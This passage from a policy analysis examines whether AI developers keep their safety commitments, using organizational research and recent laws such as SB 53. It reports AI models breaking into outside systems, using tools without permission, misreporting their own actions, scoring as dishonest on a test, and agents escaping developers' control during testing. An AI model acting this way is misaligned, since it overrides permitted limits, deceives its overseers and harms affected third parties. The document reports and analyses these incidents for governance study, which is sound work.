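OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are harder for both theories to explain, since the company seems to have given up something valuable for safety. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company also called its original Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

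OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and two related models soon afterwards. It planned to follow them in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said GPT-6.1 was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to press on without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain's description of how the model fell short.

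The August pause and the September decision relate differently to OpenAI's promises. TechSpot reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because the model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for critical capabilities even during development, so pausing parts of the work looks like keeping a commitment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were adequate when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

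GPT-6.1 failed alignment tests, and Jain did not mention a capability threshold in explaining the decision. If no published rule required OpenAI to withhold the model, the company acted more strictly than its written policy required, which is the reverse of decoupling. In that case, outsiders also do not know exactly what standard the model failed to meet or whether OpenAI will apply it next time.

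OpenAI may have lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes how quickly OpenAI had been releasing models. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and the company could still sell it without the improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers may have waited only a month or so longer for a better model.

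Releasing GPT-6.1 could also have been bad for business. A company that lets an agent work on its code or accounts would soon object if the agent misreported what it had done or used services without permission. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts tight control over faults that buyers can detect, so the decision to shelve the model does not contradict it. But the decision might also be explained without the theory, because any manager who wanted to keep customers might have made it.

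Legal and political risks also gave OpenAI reason to shelve the model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. After the Hugging Face break-in, if OpenAI had released the model despite its poor results on deception and something had gone wrong, the company would have been left with damaging records. TechSpot reports that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

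Brunsson's theory does worse here. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman joined other industry leaders in September in calling for a slower pace. OpenAI also said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If this talk had been a substitute for action, it should have made OpenAI less likely to withhold a model that same month. A defender of Brunsson could reply that OpenAI gave up a release but not progress, since it turned to future models it expected to be even more capable, though the August pause in training weakens that defense.

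Drift also explains this case poorly, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 despite a series of successful launches. However, Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor. If OpenAI judged every model mainly against the last one, a slightly worse model could pass each time and become the standard for the next. A fixed limit on deception would prevent this.

The best further evidence would be whether OpenAI also restricted GPT-6.1 inside the company. Jain said development should be safe internally as well as for users. Customers would not have noticed the model's faults in internal use, so commercial caution would explain less of the decision if OpenAI restricted it there too. If staff kept using it freely, the decision would look more like quality control.

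### Scoring the explanations

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits. Commercial, legal and political risk has its own row because it matters so much in OpenAI's case.

| Explanation | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Good: Anthropic kept what it could afford alone and dropped what rivals could exploit | Poor, unless releasing a faulty model would have lost customers |
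| Inability | Partial: the strongest safeguards were out of reach, but a pause was not | Partial: OpenAI had not fixed the faults, but it could still have released the model |
| Honest revision | Partial: the change was open and came with new reporting, but it owed much to rivals and politics | Little bearing, since OpenAI did not revise a promise |
| Drift | Partial: it fits the earlier relaxations better than version 3.0 | Poor |
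| Deception | Weak: staff overstated the promise, but no record shows that leaders planned to drop it | Poor |
| Commercial, legal and political risk | Weak: the change damaged trust and attracted criticism | Good |
| Decoupling | Partial: the promise brought legitimacy, but Anthropic withdrew it openly instead of ignoring it | Partial: buyers would have noticed the faults, but ordinary caution explains as much |
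| Organized hypocrisy | Partial: the promise of a later pause seems to have made present growth more acceptable | Poor: talk and action went in the same direction |

No explanation fits both cases well, as one would expect from the work of Crilly and colleagues. This is a reason to distrust any single explanation of all AI companies' conduct.

### What the theories add to competition

Competition is enough to explain why Anthropic did not want to pause alone, why it kept the cheaper safeguards, and why several developers wrote clauses about their rivals. It less easily explains why Anthropic promised to pause, or why staff described the promise more firmly than its text justified.

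Under the two theories, the promise reassured people who might otherwise have objected to the company's growth. Mowshowitz reports that many people worried about AI saw scaling policies as a compromise: they could accept progress now because companies would stop later if their safeguards fell behind. Habryka makes the sharper claim that staff benefited from the social license this gave them to work at Anthropic. This is close to what Brunsson described, because talk about a future pause would reduce the pressure for restraint now. Nobody can observe how much pressure there would have been without the promise. Competition may also have contributed, because trust helps a company win researchers and customers from its rivals.

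The promise affected what Anthropic did, which a purely ceremonial policy would not have done. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 while still uncertain whether they were necessary.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also makes different predictions from competition about which promises companies keep. If competition is the explanation, companies should break the promises that are most expensive to keep, whereas under Meyer and Rowan's theory they should break the ones outsiders are least likely to notice being broken.

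| | Outsiders would notice a failure | Outsiders would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to keep | Both predict that the company keeps it | Competition predicts that the company keeps it, and Meyer and Rowan predict a gap |
| Expensive to keep | Competition predicts that the company drops it, and Meyer and Rowan predict that it keeps it | Both predict a gap or a withdrawal |

Much of the evidence from Anthropic doesn't favor either explanation, because it falls in the two cells where their predictions agree. Anthropic kept its filters, which users constantly test and which proved affordable. It stopped promising to protect model weights against state-level thieves, a protection that would be extremely expensive and hard for outsiders to check.

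The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters may belong in the top right cell, because closing it was probably cheap and outsiders had not noticed it. That slightly favors Meyer and Rowan, but Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap either, so an oversight explains it just as well. GPT-6.1 belongs in the bottom left cell if withholding it was expensive, and would then favor Meyer and Rowan over competition. If an unreliable agent would have driven customers away, withholding it was cheap, so it belongs in the top left cell and favors neither explanation.

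## When gaps close: evidence from other industries

The oldest frontier safety framework dates from September 2023, so AI companies have had little time to show whether their gaps between policy and practice will last. Chemical plants, electric utilities, schools and personnel departments have had decades, and researchers have studied when their policies began to govern daily work, a change called recoupling, and when they never did. Most of this evidence concerns outside inspection, authority inside the organization, staff who believe in the policy, and when the organization adopts it.

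### A chemical industry program without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Its main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that all the association's members had to adopt. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices.

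The codes specified which functions and specialists a company needed, but the company chose its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Each year the company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the grade. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI developer that sets its own thresholds and assesses its own models is in much the same position.

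King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American manufacturers must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

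Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business and improved no faster. In the main comparison, they improved more slowly, by about 11% of a standard deviation a year. In a before-and-after comparison, which is easier to interpret, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the program began, while members' rose by less than two.

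King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms in their main comparison, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox gave most of the credit to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), though someone who saw only the total might have credited Responsible Care. Safety at AI companies could likewise improve for years for reasons other than their frameworks, and an observer would need a comparison group to know.

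A company may join a self-regulation program and then leave the effort to others. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that this is possible because the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry. Membership can also help protect a company after an accident, since the company can cite it to show that it followed accepted practice. If every company has adopted the same code, outsiders also find it harder to tell the careful ones from the careless.

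### Inspectors who can punish

The American nuclear power industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute much of the difference to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that backs the institute. The institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less economic competition, which would have made cooperation easier even without the commission.

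Short and Toffel (2010) provide stronger evidence in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a study of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. They were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance.

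The first two results are compatible. A company that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep its promise every year, but one that signs to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted once it signs. The result about poor records is discouraging because those facilities most need to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's existing willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators do not choose whom to watch at random, so unobserved differences between facilities may explain part of the association.

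Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the trade association had replaced its codes with a management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, as its representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the program, though King is not a neutral judge of this. A new management system is also still formal structure, so these changes alone do not show that emissions fell faster.

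The program may also have worked better in areas that King and Lenox did not measure. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that it substantially reduced industrial accidents, though in a separate study they also found that it had not cut emissions. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on neighbors.

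All of this research depended on public data. King and Lenox note that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers file nothing comparable to an annual count of toxic emissions.

### Someone whose job it is

Inspectors can penalize a company for ignoring its policy, but someone inside still has to carry the policy out. The best evidence on who that should be comes from employers' efforts to promote more women and black Americans. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002. They asked employers when they had adopted each of seven diversity measures, then used the employers' annual reports to the government to track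 later changes in the mix of managers.

The measures fell into three groups. Some tried to change managers' attitudes by training managers or grading them on diversity. Others tried to reduce the isolation of women and minorities through mentoring and networks. The rest made somebody responsible for diversity, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or full-time staff.

Measures that assigned responsibility had the broadest effects. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, the odds for black women by 27%, and the odds for black men by 12%. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and evaluations did the least. All four worked better in workplaces where somebody was responsible for results.

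The absolute changes were smaller than these percentages might suggest. If 2% of an employer's managers were black women (an invented figure), a 27% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.5%.

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with its own past, so fixed differences between employers can't explain the results. But a new chief executive might have set up a committee and also promoted more women for reasons unrelated to it. Employers may also have misremembered when they adopted a measure. The study is still unusually informative because it compares several measures with the same aim over three decades.

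For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a diversity committee is a panel or officer accountable for whether safety work gets done, such as those described earlier. All-staff safety training would be like the weaker measures. The comparison is loose, since a count of managers is much easier to check than the risk from a model.

### Staff who believe in the policy

Organizations sometimes need trained experts to maintain a policy they adopted for appearances. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik used interviews, documents and budget data to study a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted formal rules for allocating money because outsiders expected a modern agency to have them, but its leaders kept using their own judgment. To maintain the formal system, the agency needed people with the right training, and many of those it hired believed in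 the rules. As they gained influence, the agency began to follow them.

Nobody intended this result. The leaders had hired specialists to maintain a practice that was only for show, and the specialists put it into effect. Tilcsik's account usefully corrects Meyer and Rowan, who saw decoupling as a lasting solution, by showing that maintaining a convincing structure can bring in people who will not tolerate the gap between that structure and what the organization does.

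But the new staff had to gain power first. OpenAI's Superalignment team was also full of believers, and its research program mostly ended when they left. We cannot tell from a single agency how often believers succeed, and researchers are more likely to write about an agency that changed than about one whose specialists gave up and left.

### Early and late joiners

If the first organizations to adopt a policy want to solve a problem and later ones want to look proper, early adopters should do more to carry out the policy. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho tested this in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010). They studied Climate Challenge, a program in which American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000.

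On average, participants in the program reduced their emissions no more than other utilities did. Utilities that joined at the start made real reductions, but late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. Whether the program appeared to work therefore depended on which participants were studied.

Early joiners faced more political pressure from their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. They might have cut emissions just as much if they had joined two years later under the same pressure.

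The chemical industry gives the idea less support. King and Lenox found that firms that joined Responsible Care after 1990 did not change their performance significantly on joining, which fits the idea. But they did not find that late joiners were a worse kind of firm than the founders, and membership did not improve the founders' performance either. One likely reason is that most founders had not volunteered, but already belonged to the trade association when it made the program compulsory. An early date is therefore weak evidence about a company unless the company could have stayed out. Anthropic could have stayed out in 2023, but companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit had less choice.

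### What enforcement did to a school

Recoupling usually helps the people a policy protects, but it can be very hard on the people who must change how they work. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), by the sociologist Tim Hallett, describes two years of observation in an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long faced official demands for accountability, but its teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. A new principal, hired to take accountability seriously, began to enforce the rules.

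Teachers lost the routines they had used to make sense of their work and could no longer be sure what a good lesson was or how the principal would judge them. Hallett called this turmoil. The teachers came to remember the old arrangement as orderly and destroyed by the principal, and organized against her.

Hallett's study suggests that a company cannot close its gap simply by deciding to, because staff have adapted to the gap and some have built good work around it. A company that began to enforce a safety review its product teams had always been able to skip might expect missed deadlines, angry meetings and some resignations. Outsiders could easily take the resignations as a sign that the company was abandoning safety, as with the departures from OpenAI in 2024. It would help to know who left. If safety staff leave, they have probably lost an argument, but if the people who used to skip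 the review leave, someone may have started to enforce it.

Hallett studied only one school, which is too few to show how common such turmoil is. The study examined the teachers' experience, not whether their pupils learned more. The principal's manner may have caused some of the conflict. A slower change with more explanation might have met less resistance.

### The bait-and-switch model

*A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2021) argues that it is sometimes a mistake for outsiders to demand transparency as early as possible, which is what the research on inspection suggests they should do. Under strict scrutiny, a company that is not ready to carry out a policy may refuse to adopt it. If scrutiny is lax at first, many companies will adopt the policy for show (the bait). When scrutiny later tightens, they find it awkward to back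 out and begin to follow the policy (the switch).

The model divides companies into those that have not adopted the policy, those that have adopted it ceremonially, and those that carry it out. In each period, companies move between these states with fixed probabilities that depend on whether outsiders can see what companies do. The model is a Markov chain, so a company's next move depends on its present state and not on how it got there.

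Suppose a town with 100 restaurants introduces a voluntary food-safety code, and no restaurant has joined at the start. The percentages below are invented.

| Restaurant's present state | In a lax period | In a period with published inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scheme | 60% join for show, 40% stay out | 10% join and follow the code, 90% stay out |
| Joined for show | 10% start following the code, 90% don't | 40% start following it, 10% leave, 50% carry on as before |
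| Follows the code | 20% slip back to show, 80% keep following it | All keep following it |

With a lax first period, 60 restaurants join for show and 40 stay out. If the town then publishes inspections, 24 of the 60 start following the code, and so do four of the 40 outside it:

60 × 40% + 40 × 10% = 24 + 4 = 28

If the town had published inspections from the beginning, ten restaurants would have followed the code after the first period and nine of the remaining 90 would have joined them in the second, for a total of 19. The next table compares all four possible sequences.

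| Sequence | Follow the code | Joined for show | Outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, then inspected | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Inspected throughout | 19 | 0 | 81 |
| Inspected, then lax | 8 | 56 | 36 |
| Lax throughout | 6 | 78 | 16 |

The same two periods produce 28 compliant restaurants in one order and eight in the other. A lax start is useful only if the inspections eventually come, because without them 78 restaurants display a certificate they have not earned.

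The result depends on two conditions, which Haack and Schoeneborn set out in *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility*, an earlier and shorter version of the paper. The first is that companies seldom go straight from having no policy to carrying one out, because doing so is expensive and slow. If 20% of the restaurants outside the scheme joined in earnest under inspection, instead of 10%, inspecting throughout would produce 36 compliant restaurants and the lax start only 32. The second is that companies under scrutiny rarely abandon a policy once they follow it.

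The example also works only if at least a quarter of the restaurants that joined for show reform under inspection. Haack and Schoeneborn found that a lax start can work best even if this share is very low. In that case, most of the compliant companies must have started following the policy during the lax period, when they could experiment without being punished for mistakes. Scrutiny then kept them from slipping back. This resembles the defense of aspirational talk, but the model adds a date by which the talk must be checked.

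The 2021 version adds the condition that companies adopting the policy for show must be hypocritical, not opportunistic. Roughly, they profess more than they practice but aren't exploiting the policy for cover. Outsiders will find this motive hard to judge. Responsible Care may have failed the condition, since its members were dirtier than average and membership protected them.

According to a research summary from the University of Lausanne (2016), companies that really follow a policy come to want transparency, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell them apart from companies that only pretend to. Activists may therefore do better to hold back their criticism while few companies in an industry carry out the policy. Anthropic's support for embedded evaluators would fit the first claim, whether or not the company was thinking of its rivals' reputations.

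The model's transition probabilities are not based on empirical estimates, and Haack and Schoeneborn say that researchers still need to test the model. It also covers only where companies end up. In the example, nobody follows the code during the lax period, while inspection from the start would have made ten kitchens safer immediately. A lax period may be worthwhile if diners recover from food poisoning and later benefit from the larger number of safe kitchens, but it is much harder to justify if a single failure could kill thousands of people.

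### When courts accept the symbol

The switch also fails if the people checking are satisfied with a certificate. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers had to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written rules and internal grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that these structures showed attention to the law while leaving managers considerable freedom to carry on as before.

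Personnel specialists then promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits. Courts had given them little reason to believe this, but gradually came to agree. In two 1998 sexual harassment cases, the Supreme Court allowed employers a defense in some circumstances if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures they offered. A complaints procedure became an important part of that defense.

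Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. She and four colleagues measured it in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases where a judge treated a structure such as a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. This became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee suing had little clout and when the legal theory required the judge to assess something about the employer that could not be observed directly.

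The legal standard moved toward the structure that employers already had, so this was not recoupling. The gap between law and practice narrowed on paper, but employees may have been treated no better. Kalev and colleagues found that diversity training was among the least effective measures, so a judge who gave an employer credit for it would have been making a serious mistake.

Judicial deference does not prove that a particular procedure was a sham. Some grievance procedures resolve complaints well, and the sample could not include disputes that employees dropped or settled before a ruling. The trend is still worrying for AI safety, where regulators and judges will often have to assess things they cannot observe directly, including whether a developer followed the framework that California law requires it to have. Judges without their own technical help might well rely on the framework's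 existence, the number of staff assigned to it and the length of its reports.

### Conditions under which gaps close

| Condition | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Informed outsiders inspect the work regularly and can impose a penalty | Fairly strong: large samples in two regulated settings and the contrast with nuclear power, though none is an experiment |
| A named person or body inside must answer for results | Fairly strong: 708 workplaces over three decades, but in a field where results are easy to count |
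| The organization was willing before anyone threatened it, and has a good record | Moderate: one large study, in which willingness is hard to separate from other advantages |
| People who believe in the policy gain power, not just jobs | Weak to moderate: a detailed study of one agency |
| The organization joined early and could have stayed out | Weak to moderate: supported among electric utilities, but not in the chemical industry |
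| Managers can keep enforcing the policy while staff resist | Weak: one school shows the resistance, but not how often it defeats enforcement |
| Scrutiny starts lax and becomes strict before the harm is serious | Weak: a formal model with untested probabilities |
| Judges and inspectors examine results and do not settle for structures | Moderate: 1,024 court opinions show growing deference, but not how much discrimination it allowed |

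## How to forecast whether an AI developer's gap will close

A gap between policy and practice can close upward, when the company brings its practice up to the policy (recoupling), or downward, when the company weakens the policy until its existing practice complies. Suppose the restaurant's cooks keep serving chicken that has been unrefrigerated for five hours, although the binder allows only four. The owner can make them throw it out sooner or raise the binder's limit to six.

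Evidence from other industries suggests that a developer will improve its practice to match its policy when outsiders can inspect that practice, penalties exceed the cost of complying, and insiders who believe in the policy hold real authority. It is more likely to weaken the policy to match its practice when scrutiny rises but compliance stays expensive and the promise is voluntary. If nobody is checking, the gap will probably stay open.

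### The cost of each way out

A company that is breaking a promise can start keeping it, continue breaking it, or weaken it. Complying costs C. Openly weakening the promise costs W, mostly in lost trust. If p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the company, and F is what it then loses, continuing to break the promise costs p × F on average. A company that picks the cheapest option will close the gap by complying if C is the smallest of the three, or by weakening the promise if W is. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

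| Situation | Comply | Go on breaking | Weaken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little scrutiny | 50 | 5% × 100 = 5 | 10 | The gap stays open |
| Close scrutiny of a voluntary promise | 50 | 60% × 100 = 60 | 10 | It closes downward |
| Close scrutiny of a legal minimum | 50 | 60% × 100 = 60 | Illegal | It closes upward |
| The same, but the only loss is a $1 million fine | 50 | 60% × 1 = 0.6 | Illegal | The gap stays open |

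From the first row to the second, the chance of getting caught rises twelvefold, but nobody becomes safer, because the company has an easier option than complying. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment looks much like the case in the second row.

Insiders with authority change how difficult these options are. A safety officer who can block a release makes it harder for the company to keep breaking its promise, and researchers who might resign make it harder to weaken the promise. But the model applies only if the company knows about the gap. Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its filters, so it never weighed the options. In a case like that, inspection helps by revealing the gap to the company.

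### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now turn parts of safety frameworks into legal duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | A framework on ten topics, and a report with each new model | A framework and other risk documents | Summaries where these help to manage risk; regulators get the full documents |
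| Whether its own framework binds it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely | A new state office | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, and then comply with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law doesn't set the standards or methods. A developer may also change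 its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The Seoul commitments are less clear about timing. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late on one reading of them and on time on another. The deadline would be clear under SB 53, if the model was large enough for the law to cover it. A company could still claim that a release was mainly for evaluation, which the law does not treat as deployment, but this would be hard to argue for a model offered to hundreds of millions of people.

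Verification is the weak part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

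New York's law ended up close to California's. The final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, requires large developers to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed a section protecting employees who report dangers. However, New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department uses that power to specify what a framework must contain, New York's law could become considerably stricter than California's without another vote.

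The EU's Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Williams and Freund note that the Code's safety and security chapter spells out the Act's requirements for the most capable models. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so Anthropic still has a kind of pause commitment in Europe, though a weak one because each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

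The fines in the table come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover, the full 3% fine would be $600 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would mean an expected loss of $60 million, more than the $50 million cost of compliance in the example above. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But the EU's power to fine is only four months old, and companies will give it less weight until they see whether the AI Office uses it.

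### Why fining broken promises can reward vague ones

Suppose the town fines any restaurant $1,000 each time it breaks a rule in its own food-safety binder. One restaurant has the four-hour rule for chicken, and its cooks break it three times a year. Another restaurant's binder says that cooks "will consider" how long chicken has been out, and they often leave it out for eight hours. The first restaurant pays $3,000 a year and the second pays nothing, although the first serves safer chicken. The first restaurant's owner can avoid the fines most cheaply by copying the second's wording.

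If the health code sets a four-hour limit for everyone, neither restaurant gains anything by weakening the rule in its binder. A legal minimum likewise keeps developers from closing the gap by weakening their written commitments, provided that it sets what they must do and not only which topics they must address. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to address outside assessment, but the developer could write that it will consider using assessors as appropriate, which would cover the topic and promise almost nothing.

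Companies have already relied on unclear wording in their safety frameworks. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. That classification appeared to trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability for which it had no robust test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did not find the wording ambiguous.

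Developers can also dispute what a precise numerical limit covers. A week after xAI promised to release only models that were dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A regulator enforcing such a framework would need the power to decide what it means, preferably before a model is released.

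Detailed legal standards also have a drawback. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53's open-endedness may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to know the best methods. Wijen's trade-off between firm rules and room for judgment supports that concern. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for better rules, and leaves open how detailed frameworks should be.

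Gallagher prefers an arrangement like the one for company accounts in the United States, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government would set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. This could keep the standards current, but the private bodies might compete for developers' business by being lenient, so the result would depend heavily on how strictly the government licensed them.

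### Anthropic's second framework

When SB 53 passed, Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and could have made it the document the law requires the company to follow. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It wrote that this would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice.

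Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and objects that it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this view, Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, responded to a binding law by promising less under it. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies, because the framework is easy to comply with.

Anthropic's choice can also be read more favorably. A company that can be fined for every lapse has good reason to limit the legal document to commitments it is sure it can keep. If Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy for both purposes, its lawyers might have removed the ambitious parts. Keeping two documents lets a company state an ideal it doesn't yet meet, which defenders of aspirational talk would welcome, but it also makes the ideal easy to withdraw. When Anthropic published the compliance framework,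 it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment. SB 53 didn't prevent this because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

The legal minimum does seem to have affected which risks the compliance framework covers. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. According to Anthropic's December 2025 description, the compliance framework covers all of these, as does SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

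SB 53 also restricts what a developer can say about its voluntary policy. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy and knew that it didn't, California could sue over the claim even though it could not enforce the policy itself.

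### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside companies' systems without permission. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August. His office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the state sued on 16 November.

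The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to comply with its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

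The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and may be more expensive for OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct, which could come to far more than $1 million.

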